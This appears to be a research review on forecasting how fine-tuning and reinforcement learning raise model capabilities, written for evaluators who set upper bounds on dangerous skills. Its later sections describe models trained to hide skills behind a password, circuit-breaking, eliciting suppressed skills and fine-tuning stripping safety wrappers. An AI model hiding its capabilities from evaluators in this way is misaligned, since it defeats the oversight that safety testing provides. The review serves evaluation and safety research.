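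The slope of the rectified curve on such a plot shows why it first steepens and later flattens:

slope = −β × *D*^β/(*D*ₗ + *D*^β) × (*L* − *E*)/*L*.

The first fraction compares what fine-tuning has contributed with the total, including what the model knew beforehand. It is close to 0 at first, when a few hundred examples add little to a whole pretraining run, and it approaches 1 as fine-tuning comes to dominate. The second fraction is the share of the remaining loss that data can still remove. It shrinks towards 0 as the loss nears its floor. The slope is steepest between these two extremes, at

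*D*₀ = (*D*ₗ² + *BD*ₗ/*E*)^(1/(2β)).

In the experiments, harder tasks reached the power phase later and stronger models reached it sooner. These effects work against each other when a frontier model learns a very hard task, such as finding unknown software flaws, so it is difficult to guess where the model would be on its curve after a few hundred examples. Lin and colleagues noticed that almost all their models entered the power phase once their loss fell below about 2.2 nats, a value that other researchers had linked to the emergence of new abilities. Lin and colleagues had no explanation for this threshold, and it comes from small models that are now old, so it would be an unreliable guide for an evaluator today.

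### Which way a straight line goes wrong

As an invented example, suppose a task follows the rectified law with *B* = 200, *D*ₗ = 100, β = 0.5 and *E* = 1. The loss is 3 nats before fine-tuning, the pre-learned data are equivalent to 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and the curve is steepest on log-log axes at 30,000 examples.

One evaluator tests fine-tuning with 100 and 1,600 examples and draws a straight line through the two results on a log-log plot. Another, with a much larger budget, does the same with 90,000 and 1 million examples. The last column of the table shows a second rectified law, with a floor of zero, that also fits the first evaluator's results.

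| Examples | True loss | Early line | Late line | Second law, with *E* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.82 | 2.82 | | 2.82 |
| 1,600 | 2.43 | 2.43 | | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.20 | | 1.96 |
| 90,000 | 1.50 | 1.96 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 1.18 | 1.72 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| 100 million | 1.02 | 1.34 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The early line underestimates the gains. At 1 million examples it gives a loss of 1.72 when the true figure is 1.18. This is the dangerous direction for an upper bound, because the deployed system would turn out to be more capable than its evaluators had predicted. The late line overestimates the gains and eventually passes below the floor. That could lead a developer to hold back a safe system, but it would not make a dangerous one look safe. (The early line would go below the floor too, but only at around 24 billion examples.)

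Replacing the straight line with the rectified law doesn't solve the first evaluator's problem. The second law in the table has *B* ≈ 300.5, *D*ₗ ≈ 99.3 and β ≈ 0.433. If the evaluator had also tested 200, 400 and 800 examples, the two laws would still have agreed to within about 0.001 nats at each size, far less than the noise in a real experiment. At 1 million examples, one gives a loss of 1.18 and the other 0.60. Early results contain almost no information about the floor, so an evaluator who wants to use them to set a ceiling needs another way to estimate the floor.

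Lin and colleagues wanted to choose which model to fine-tune without training every candidate on a full dataset, but fitting the whole law was unstable when they had little data. Instead, they start with the largest amount of data they can train on, halve it repeatedly, and fit a straight line to the results. When a new result falls too far from the line, they take this as a sign of the pre-power phase and stop adding points, so that the line is fitted only to the power phase. The method works less well when every available point is in the pre-power phase, though they say an evaluator can detect this from how badly a straight line fits.

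### Later tests of the rectified law

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, tested the rectified law on far more data. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on between 100,000 and 7.4 million machine-written maths problems. They fitted the law to the error rate on MATH, a benchmark of maths problems at several levels of difficulty, rather than to loss. The rectified law fitted the results at all three sizes. The plain power law did not fit the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, the only one for which they show the comparison, perhaps because the model had already learned some maths. Pre-learned data still mattered at 100,000 examples and above, which is a little surprising because Lin and colleagues had expected the early phase to be over by then.

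Qin and colleagues also extended their curves to 4 trillion tokens, almost 900 times the largest amount they tested. The projected accuracy there is 84.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 83.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger model was 11 points ahead at the largest amount tested. Small errors in the fitted floors seem a more likely explanation than the smaller model really overtaking the larger one.

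Their other experiments show that a curve can flatten because of the data rather than the model. Starting from 2,000 documents, they generated up to 300,000 questions by several methods and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on them. Accuracy stopped improving when they repeatedly rephrased about 6,500 seed questions, but it was still rising at 300,000 questions when they recombined concepts from the documents into new questions. An evaluator who expanded a small collection of hacking exercises by rewording them could see a similar plateau and might mistake it for the limit of the model's ability.

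Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the two phases theoretically in *LENSLLM*. They keep the rectified law but replace the fitted constant *D*ₗ with an estimate, computed from the model, of how much of its initial error would remain after a given number of training steps. This is an odd substitute, because the estimate is larger when the model starts further from the right answers, whereas *D*ₗ is larger when the model already knows more. The method did help with choosing models, and they report a relative accuracy of up to 91.1%. That score measures how close the chosen model comes to the best one available, and a method can rank models well without predicting how capable any of them will become.

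Their theory includes an upper bound, but it is the wrong kind for this purpose. With *n* training examples, and with high probability, they show that the loss on new data is at most

(1 + ε) × (measured loss) + *C*₃/*n*^β₃ + (a term that shrinks like 1/*n*^(3/4)),

where ε is a small positive number and *C*₃ and β₃ depend on the model and the task. An upper bound on loss guarantees that the model will be at least so good. A safety case needs the opposite, a guarantee that the loss will not fall below some level, and nothing in this result supplies one. It also doesn't obviously explain the slow start. Zeng and colleagues attribute the early phase to the last term and the later phase to the one before it, but the sum of two terms like these can only flatten on a log-log plot, and the puzzle was why the curve steepens.

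### From loss to task scores

Loss is convenient to fit because it changes smoothly, but evaluators care about whether the model completes the task. Within one model, dataset and training method, O'Neill and colleagues found that runs with lower loss generally got higher scores from an automated judge. The relationship broke down across model families. Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks and still scored worse. It also broke down over repeated training. While the loss on unseen examples rose after the second pass, the judged score stayed level or went up through the eighth. A rising loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped getting better at the task, and an evaluator who stops training when the loss turns upwards may record too low a ceiling. (The training examples had been written to satisfy the same judge, so the judge is not fully independent.)

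Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fitted accuracy directly. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning, with up to 10,000 examples for most of them. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples roughly as

*P* = *cD*^(1/*b*),

where *c* and *b* are constants for each model and task. The curves were more regular for maths, coding and multi-step questions than for instruction following.

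Like the earlier formula for token budgets, this one has no ceiling, so it must fail at some point. Suppose accuracy doubles from 20% to 40% when the data grow from 100 examples to 10,000. The formula then gives 80% at 1 million examples and 160% at 100 million. The real curve must bend long before that, but the fitted part doesn't show where. An evaluator who kept using the formula would eventually get a bound of 100%, which is uninformative because accuracy can never exceed 100%.

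The same experiments suggest that slopes measured on small models may not apply to large ones. Raghavendra and colleagues tested models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the larger models' accuracy curves bent upwards as the data increased, rather than simply shifting upwards. O'Neill and colleagues found nearly parallel curves, but they measured loss over a narrower range of model sizes. Both results could be right, because equal percentage drops in loss need not produce equal gains in accuracy. If they are, an evaluator who used a small model's accuracy gains to predict a large model's would underestimate them.

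Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' wrong answers by type. The models learned most of what they would learn about the expected format from about 100 examples, but their reasoning errors kept falling with more data, and the total number of mistakes closely followed the reasoning errors. An accuracy curve can therefore mix quick gains in format with slower gains in reasoning. After a short fine-tuning run, a model's answers can have the expected format even though most of the possible improvement is still to come.

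Measured performance also depends on how the evaluator scores the answers. In another comparison, Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The chat-trained copy got 14.7% of a set of maths problems right and the maths-trained copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged which response was better, it preferred the chat-trained copy's answers 84% of the time. A learning curve based on such preferences would have measured the style of the answers rather than their correctness.

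### Skills that need different amounts of data

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, compared three skills in Llama models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on fractions of three datasets, from 1/256 of each up to the whole. General conversational ability appeared with around 1,000 examples and improved only slowly afterwards. Mathematical reasoning kept improving with more data at every model size. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found some evidence of continued gains on dangerous material too, with open models' gains on hazardous chemistry tasks growing with the amount of fine-tuning data.

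A plateau on one skill is therefore poor evidence of a plateau on another, even in the same model. If evaluators fine-tuned a model to hold a persuasive conversation and its score leveled off after 1,000 examples, they could not assume that its hacking score would do the same. They would need to plot score against number of examples separately for each dangerous skill, with enough data to show whether the curve had started to flatten.

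Dong and colleagues found that in their two smaller models, scores on coding, the ordinary skill closest to hacking, changed too irregularly with more data to give a usable curve. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the coding score rose by roughly the same amount each time the data quadrupled. They suggest that the training examples did not closely resemble the test problems, and that only the largest model could pick out what the two had in common. If so, evaluators who train a model on simple hacking puzzles and test it on realistic attacks might get an irregular or flat curve from one model and a steady climb from its larger successor, even with the same examples and test.

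## How far ahead have such curves been shown to predict?

Most forecasts that researchers have checked against later results extended only two to four times ahead. In reinforcement learning, fitted curves have matched results at 2 to 2.8 times the compute used for the fit. Forecasts of when a skill will first appear have worked up to about 4 times ahead in pretraining compute. Longer forecasts exist, but one was scored only on how well it ranked models, and another was for a model that did not learn at all. The pooled coding assistant in the earlier example would need a forecast 12,500 times ahead.

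### Predicting when a skill will appear

A model can score no better than chance on a task through most of its pretraining and then begin to improve. The emergence point is the model's pretraining loss (its loss on general text, not on the task) when it first beats chance. Stronger models have lower pretraining loss, so a low emergence point means only strong models beat chance on the task.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict the emergence point from models that had not yet reached it. Their method relies on their finding that fine-tuning on a task moved the emergence point towards weaker models, and that more data moved it further. A model that performs at chance when prompted may therefore beat chance after fine-tuning, which gives some warning of what a stronger model will do without fine-tuning.

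They described a model's score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = *A* × max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*.

*L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score at chance level, and *A* is how fast the score climbs once *L* drops below the emergence point *E*(*D*). The emergence point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D* through what they call an emergence law:

*E*(*D*) = *k* log(*D*)^α + *C*,

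where *k*, α and *C* are constants fitted to the results. A plain power law in *D*, without the logarithm, generally gave worse predictions.

The test used checkpoints of the open model OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). When prompted with a few worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four, while the larger models passed the emergence point before their training ended, so Snell and colleagues could fit the law to the 3-billion-parameter model and check it on the larger ones.

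They fine-tuned the small checkpoints on subsets of each benchmark's training data and fitted all the constants together. They gave the most weight to the smallest subsets, which often had a few hundred examples. Then they set *D* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt and calculated the emergence point for a model with no fine-tuning. All four predictions met their standard for success, which was to fall within 0.1 nats of the true value, and some were much closer.

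To test how early they could have made these predictions, they removed the later checkpoints and refitted the law. On MMLU, the forecast still worked when the earliest model to show the skill had used 4.3 times more pretraining compute than any model in the fit. The lead was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure slightly overstates how far ahead the method predicts reliably, because a forecast with a shorter lead narrowly failed.

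Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters. They acknowledge that a fourfold lead is much smaller than the thousandfold lead OpenAI had reported, though OpenAI's forecast was for skills that smaller models already showed.

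This method extrapolates down to fewer examples, which is the bigger difficulty for an evaluator who wants to bound later learning. Going from, say, 300 fine-tuning examples to a prompt with five is a factor of 60, and the method can't go much further because a prompt can't have fewer than one. The exact end point made little difference to the predictions. A deployed system moves towards more examples than anyone has tested, and the experiment doesn't show whether the emergence law still holds there.

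### Running the emergence law upwards

An evaluator could still turn the law round and ask how many examples a particular model would need before it first beat chance. If α = 1, the emergence point is *k* log(*D*) + *C*. The model reaches it when this equals its own pretraining loss *L*, so

*D* = *e*^((*L* − *C*)/*k*).

As an invented example, suppose *k* is 0.05, *C* is 1.6 and the model's pretraining loss is 2.1 nats. The exponent is then (2.1 − 1.6)/0.05 = 10, and the model needs about 22,000 examples.

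Suppose the predicted emergence point is wrong by 0.1 nats, the largest error Snell and colleagues would have allowed in a successful prediction. The exponent changes by 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the data requirement changes by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. The model might need as few as 3,000 examples or as many as 163,000. CodeBot, the imaginary assistant that collects 100 useful corrections a day, would reach the lower figure after a month and the higher one after about four and a half years. The evaluator couldn't tell CodeBot's developer whether the skill would appear before the next scheduled test.

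An error of 0.02 nats would change the data requirement by a factor of only 1.5. But the value of *k* matters just as much. The forecast is least reliable when *k* is small, meaning that extra fine-tuning data moves the emergence point slowly. If *k* were 0.02 instead of 0.05, an error of 0.1 nats would change the data requirement by a factor of about 150.

To fit the law, the evaluator also needs some models that beat chance after fine-tuning. If a developer's best model stays at chance even after fine-tuning on every available example, its earlier checkpoints will too, because their pretraining loss is higher, and the evaluator cannot fit the law. The method could work for a small model whose developer also has larger ones trained on the same text. But it gives no estimate for a new frontier model that has failed the test completely, which is when a developer would most want one.

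If the model does beat chance, the evaluator wants to know how high its score will go. With α = 1, the formula adds *Ak* log 2 to the score every time the data double, with no ceiling. Snell and colleagues chose that shape because its sharp corner marks the emergence point, not to forecast scores far beyond that point.

### Extending the rectified law 512 times

The rectified law from the previous section, *L*(*D*) = *B*/(*D*ₗ + *D*^β) + *E*, was made for fine-tuning data and has a floor, so it seems better suited to prediction. (*L* is now the loss on the task, and *E* is again the floor, not the emergence point.) But the floor is hard to estimate from early results, as the earlier example showed, even when β is known in advance.

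Suppose the evaluator knows that β is exactly 0.5, and fine-tunes a model on 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples. One law that fits the results has *B* = 2000, *D*ₗ = 1000 and a floor of 0.5 nats. Another has *B* = 467, *D*ₗ = 466 and a floor of 1.5 nats. The two agree to within 0.001 nats at all five sizes. The table extends both to 1,638,400 examples, 512 times the largest size tested. The last column gives values from a straight line on a log-log plot, drawn through the low-floor law's values at 200 and 3,200 examples.

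| Examples | Law with floor 0.5 | Law with floor 1.5 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 3,200 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 25,600 | 2.22 | 2.25 | 2.34 |
| 102,400 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| 1,638,400 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 2.22 |

At the deployed volume, the possible losses are 1.38, 1.77 and 2.22 nats. On a typical token, the model would give the right answer a probability of about 25%, 17% or 11%.

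The straight line is the most worrying fit because an evaluator who saw those five results might well draw it. The loss falls by only 0.08 nats over the whole tested range, so the model seems to have nearly stopped learning. But if the low-floor law is true, the model is still in its pre-power phase, and its curve will keep getting steeper until about 5 million examples. The line predicts a loss of 2.22 at 1.6 million examples, whereas under that law the model would reach this loss at about 25,600.

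More precise measurement would not let the evaluator tell the two laws apart within this budget. When Lin and colleagues fitted the rectified law to real results, their average error was equivalent to about 0.017 nats at the losses in this example. The two laws do not differ by that much until about 20,000 examples, more than six times the evaluator's budget. A real evaluator would also have to estimate β.

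Lin and colleagues used samples ranging from one eighth to one 512th of a dataset to predict how well 30 models would perform after fine-tuning on all of it. This factor of 512 is the longest extrapolation of fine-tuning data that any study discussed here has compared with real results. Because they wanted to pick the best model, they scored the predictions by their correlation with the true results across the models. That correlation could be a perfect 1 even if every predicted loss were half a nat too high.

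Lin and colleagues' method fits a straight line to the results that seem to be in the power phase. With one eighth of the data, its correlations were between 0.91 and 0.99. With one 512th, the correlation was still 0.91 for summarisation, but it fell to 0.62 for translation and 0.46 for the mixture of instruction-following tasks, the hardest of the three. Fitting the whole rectified law did no better on any of the three and did worse on two. The method was still good at its intended job, since the model it chose was usually close to the best available. A developer choosing a model can tolerate errors that all go in the same direction, but a shared underestimate would make an upper bound fail.

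### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Some deployed systems, such as Cursor's coding agent, learn from rewards, so curves from reinforcement learning are a closer match for them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public study of such curves, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI processor running for an hour). They trained models mainly on maths problems whose answers a program could check. To measure progress, they set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection and periodically had the model attempt each one 16 times.

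They fitted the average success rate *R* with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

*C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the success rate at the start and *A* is now the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how sharply the curve rises. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data.

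Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 45,000, a factor of 2.8. In smaller experiments, they extended curves from 8,000 GPU-hours to 16,000. When they repeated one of these smaller runs three times, the estimated ceiling varied by at most 0.015, and they suggest treating 0.02 as the margin of error.

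The choice of curve affected the predicted ceiling far more than this margin suggests. On the 100,000-hour run, the success rate levelled off near 0.65, and the sigmoid put the ceiling at 0.645. A power law fitted to nearly the same data, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, gave a ceiling of 1.0. When Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. They searched only for sigmoid ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so the sigmoid could not have given 1.0, but a value well inside that range is still good evidence. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the later part of the run, and an evaluator trying to save compute would not have that data.

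The forecasts also started late in learning. The constants for the 100,000-hour run imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by the end. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when the forecast started and 98% by the end. The extrapolated part of each curve was therefore nearly flat, and the study does not show whether a sigmoid fitted to the first third of the gain would have found the same ceiling. Forecasting is harder for an evaluator whose model is still improving quickly than it was for Khatri and colleagues.

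Another limitation is that Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training repeatedly on the same roughly 53,000 problems. That approach suits an evaluator who has a fixed set of hacking exercises and wants to know what longer training on them would achieve. But a deployed system keeps meeting new tasks, and the ceiling for one set of problems doesn't limit what it could learn from others.

The ceiling also depends on how the model is trained. Doing one step of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Letting the model write longer answers raised it from 0.61 to 0.645. Some training methods that looked better at first levelled off lower, and others broke down. A version of the widely used GRPO method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers ran over the length limit. A developer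 who improved the training method partway through a deployment would therefore need a new forecast, even if nothing else changed.

In a follow-up from Berkeley, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to reinforcement learning results, then checked how well each curve predicted performance later in training. How reliable the predictions were depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. Their theory justifies both curves only as local approximations, so it gives no reason to trust either one far outside the fitted range. This matters for a bound because only the sigmoid has a ceiling.

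Cheng and colleagues also measured how training a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems affected their other skills. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. If ordinary coding work affects hacking skill as inconsistently, even a perfect forecast of how well an assistant will learn its everyday job would be little help in predicting how dangerous it will become.

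### Tasks that do not follow a curve

All of these methods assume that performance follows some regular curve, and for many tasks nobody has found one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed another team's published results on 46 benchmarks. "Downstream" means the tasks people care about, as opposed to the prediction loss that training reduces directly. On 18 of the 46 benchmarks (39%), the score improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell, along a curve that a simple transformation would turn into a straight line.

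On some of the other 28, scores got worse as the models got better. On others, scores rose and then fell, were too noisy to follow, or showed no trend. On the rest, scores stayed low and then shot up, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling. These breakthrough tasks are the most worrying for safety, because results before the jump follow a different pattern from results after it, so even a careful fit to the early results won't predict the later ones.

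They also compared two studies that used some of the same benchmarks, and found that a task could look regular in one and irregular in the other. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which gave the models fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range. An evaluator who fine-tunes on 200 to 3,200 examples could similarly mistake a short stretch of a rising curve for a flat one.

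The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fitted a particular kind of curve, not the share of forecasts that succeeded, and it concerns pretraining instead of fine-tuning. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed other people's data and accept that better methods might make more tasks predictable. Still, the benchmarks were well known, and nobody had chosen them for being hard to predict. An evaluator would need positive evidence that a given hacking or biology test behaves like the 18 tasks that fitted the curve and not like the 28 that didn't.

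A year later, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still described the record of downstream forecasts as mixed. Carefully chosen metrics, such as those that give partial credit, can remove some of the irregularity but not all. The paper reports that predicting scores from pretraining loss, as Snell and colleagues did, has been more successful than predicting them from model size or compute. Models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities even when they differ in size or architecture, provided they were pretrained on the same data.

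That condition is a serious problem for a system that learns in use, because its training data change every day and differ from those of any model it might be compared with. Two copies of CodeBot could have the same loss on general text after six months, but if one had worked with security researchers and the other with web designers, there would be no reason to expect them to get the same hacking score.

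### Rare behaviour in a model that does not change

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made accurate forecasts over much larger factors, but for a different quantity. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they tried to predict whether a model that behaved well on 1,000 test queries would do something dangerous when it received 100,000. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested Claude models that were current then but are old now.

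A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each query. Even tiny probabilities can be useful, because if the highest among 1,000 queries is clearly greater than the highest among 100, the difference gives some idea of how high it will be among 100,000.

If *p* is the probability for the worst query expected among *n*, their method assumes that

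−ln *p* = *a*/*n*^*b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the ten worst queries in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. As an invented example, suppose −ln *p* is 10 for the worst of 100 queries and 7 for the worst of 1,000. Each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.7, so it would be 3.43 for the worst of 100,000. The probability of a harmful answer to the worst query would rise from 0.09% at 1,000 queries to about 3% at 100,000.

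In their main test, they generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the formula to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to predict the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated a hundredfold, from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all the settings was a factor of about 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that an error of that size made little absolute difference.

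Jones and colleagues also reported that their method predicted too low a probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the worst ones. Even the better method would therefore fail as an upper bound about a third of the time unless the evaluator added a margin. Few of the other studies report how often their predictions were too low, though anyone setting an upper bound would want to know.

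These results are encouraging for predicting behavior at larger scale, but they depend on the model staying the same. Each query in the test has a fixed probability of producing a harmful answer, and a larger deployment draws more queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues left the effect of changing the kind of query to later work. In a system that keeps learning, the probabilities also change.

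Even modest learning could raise the risk as much as a large increase in use. In the invented example, suppose a few months of experience reduced −ln *p* by 30% for every query. The worst of 1,000 queries would then be as dangerous as the worst of 10,000 had been at release, and the worst of 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about 9% of the time instead of 3%. To allow for this, the evaluator would have to predict the 30% reduction, which again means forecasting how the system learns.

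## Why can a few hundred examples unlock a skill?

A few hundred examples, or sometimes only one, can unlock a skill if the model already has it but isn't using it. Teaching a skill the model lacks takes much more data, and the model's score may hardly move for most of the training. Before fine-tuning, an evaluator can't tell which situation applies because the model fails the test in both. Experiments with deliberately hidden skills suggest that a small fine-tuning budget usually recovers most of what the model can do, as long as the evaluator has good examples. With poor examples, the score levels off below what the model can do, and a deployed system might exceed that score after seeing a few better examples.

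### Bringing out a skill and teaching one

A latent capability is a skill that a model has in some form but does not show when prompted in the ordinary way. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use information theory to explain why such a skill can appear so quickly. Their example is the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses. A model that can already produce all three needs only one example to learn which kind the task calls for.

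More generally, if a model is undecided among *m* rules and an example fits only one of them, the example removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty. Settling a choice among 1,024 rules takes 10 bits. A long worked answer can easily carry that much information, but the answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits on average. (Donoway and colleagues suggest that even a yes-or-no label can convey many bits. A very surprising one can, but the average can't exceed 1 bit.)

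If the model lacks the skill, none of its existing rules will do, and training has to build a new one. To measure how much a model takes in from its training data, Donoway and colleagues add up how much worse it was at each step than at the end:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − *L*) + (ℓ₂ − *L*) + … + (ℓₙ − *L*).

EDL stands for excess description length. ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the loss on new examples after training ends. Suppose the loss on a latent skill falls from 3 nats to 1 after the model trains on one example, while the loss on a skill it has to be taught stays at 3 until it has trained on 100 examples, then drops to 1.

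| Examples used | Latent skill: final loss | Latent skill: EDL | Taught skill: final loss | Taught skill: EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |

Both losses end at 1 nat, but the model takes in 100 times as much information for the taught skill. An evaluator who stopped at 50 examples would measure an EDL of zero for that skill. Donoway and colleagues show that EDL is also zero when the training answers are random and there is nothing to learn, so the evaluator couldn't yet tell a skill that is slow to learn from one that is impossible to learn.

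Real curves are less abrupt, but a skill with many components can behave a little like this. Suppose a hacking technique depends on 100 facts and each training example shows one of them at random. Covering all 100 takes about 519 examples on average. The first 200 examples cover about 87, so a model that needs every fact still fails. This might help explain the slow start in Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning curves, although they explained it differently.

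Donoway and colleagues report that companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning showed the predicted difference between latent and taught skills. As the dataset grew, the information gained per token fell steadily for latent skills but rose at first for taught ones. An evaluator could calculate this from ordinary training logs and a test set, so the diagnostic takes fairly little extra work. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, though, and they leave open whether the measure can predict a ceiling.

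The curve for a latent skill is therefore of little use for predicting the curve for a taught one, even in the same model. The latent skill's curve jumps and then flattens, because after the jump the model has little left to learn from the examples. An evaluator who treats that plateau as the model's limit leaves out whatever longer teaching could add. The taught skill's curve may start flat, and extrapolating from that part would miss the later climb.

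### Models trained to hide a skill

To find out whether fine-tuning recovers all of a latent skill, researchers need a model whose real ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Each model's score with the password was its ceiling. They then fine-tuned each model without using the password and compared its new score with that ceiling.

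In the coding experiment, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 supplied the good demonstrations. The other main tasks were maths, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code.

On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred, which Greenblatt and colleagues attribute to its short answers, since each gives the model less information and is easier to memorise. This is consistent with the fact that a four-option answer carries at most 2 bits.

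The recovery usually spread beyond the subject of the demonstrations. Training on one area of maths unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password. However, demonstrations from a subject where the model had not learned to hide its ability did little to unlock its hidden abilities in other subjects. An evaluator with only harmless examples might therefore fail to bring out a dangerous skill.

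When Greenblatt and colleagues used poor demonstrations, generated by the weaker model Llama 7B, the locked models surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own ceilings, no matter how many demonstrations they trained on. This matters in practice because Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Even accurate demonstrations did not always unlock the full skill. On code critiques, training on the reference answers left a large gap, while training on answers from the strong model behind the lock nearly closed it. So the demonstrations must be both good and of a kind the model can imitate.

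If evaluators can grade answers but can't write good ones, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64 in each of 50 rounds, for 32,000 answers in all. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and critiques. It worked less well in maths, where the locked model rarely wrote a correct answer to learn from. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the locked model produced only random tokens.

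These models may be easier to unlock than one whose skill is hidden for some natural reason, because their developers trained them to do the task well shortly before hiding the skill. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch with the lock in place, on a toy task of applying functions to digits. Those models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not much.

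*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) tested several elicitation methods on models with hidden skills, some hidden by a more robust technique called circuit-breaking. Many methods worked on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. On open-ended coding, the study found that only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered the circuit-broken models' skills, so prompting alone would have missed them.

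An earlier experiment suggests why suppressed skills come back so fast. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built small models whose inner workings they knew. (This is Samyak Jain, not the Jain who wrote about Cursor.) One model contained a program for counting a particular letter in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a second letter, using strings in which the second letter's count always exceeded the first's by the same number. The model could get the right answer by counting the first letter and adding that number.

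Jain and colleagues call this kind of thin addition a wrapper. They could often restore the original behaviour by removing a few weights or neurons, and further training on a related task restored it within a few gradient steps (single adjustments of the weights). They also found signs of this in models trained on simple English stories. They warn that fine-tuning a model on an apparently unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. A system that updates its weights on ordinary work could lose its wrapper in the same way, even if nobody starts a fine-tuning run.

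### How small a change can be

Another way to judge whether a skill was already there is to limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which take up at most 200 bytes at 16 bits each, could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, in models with billions.

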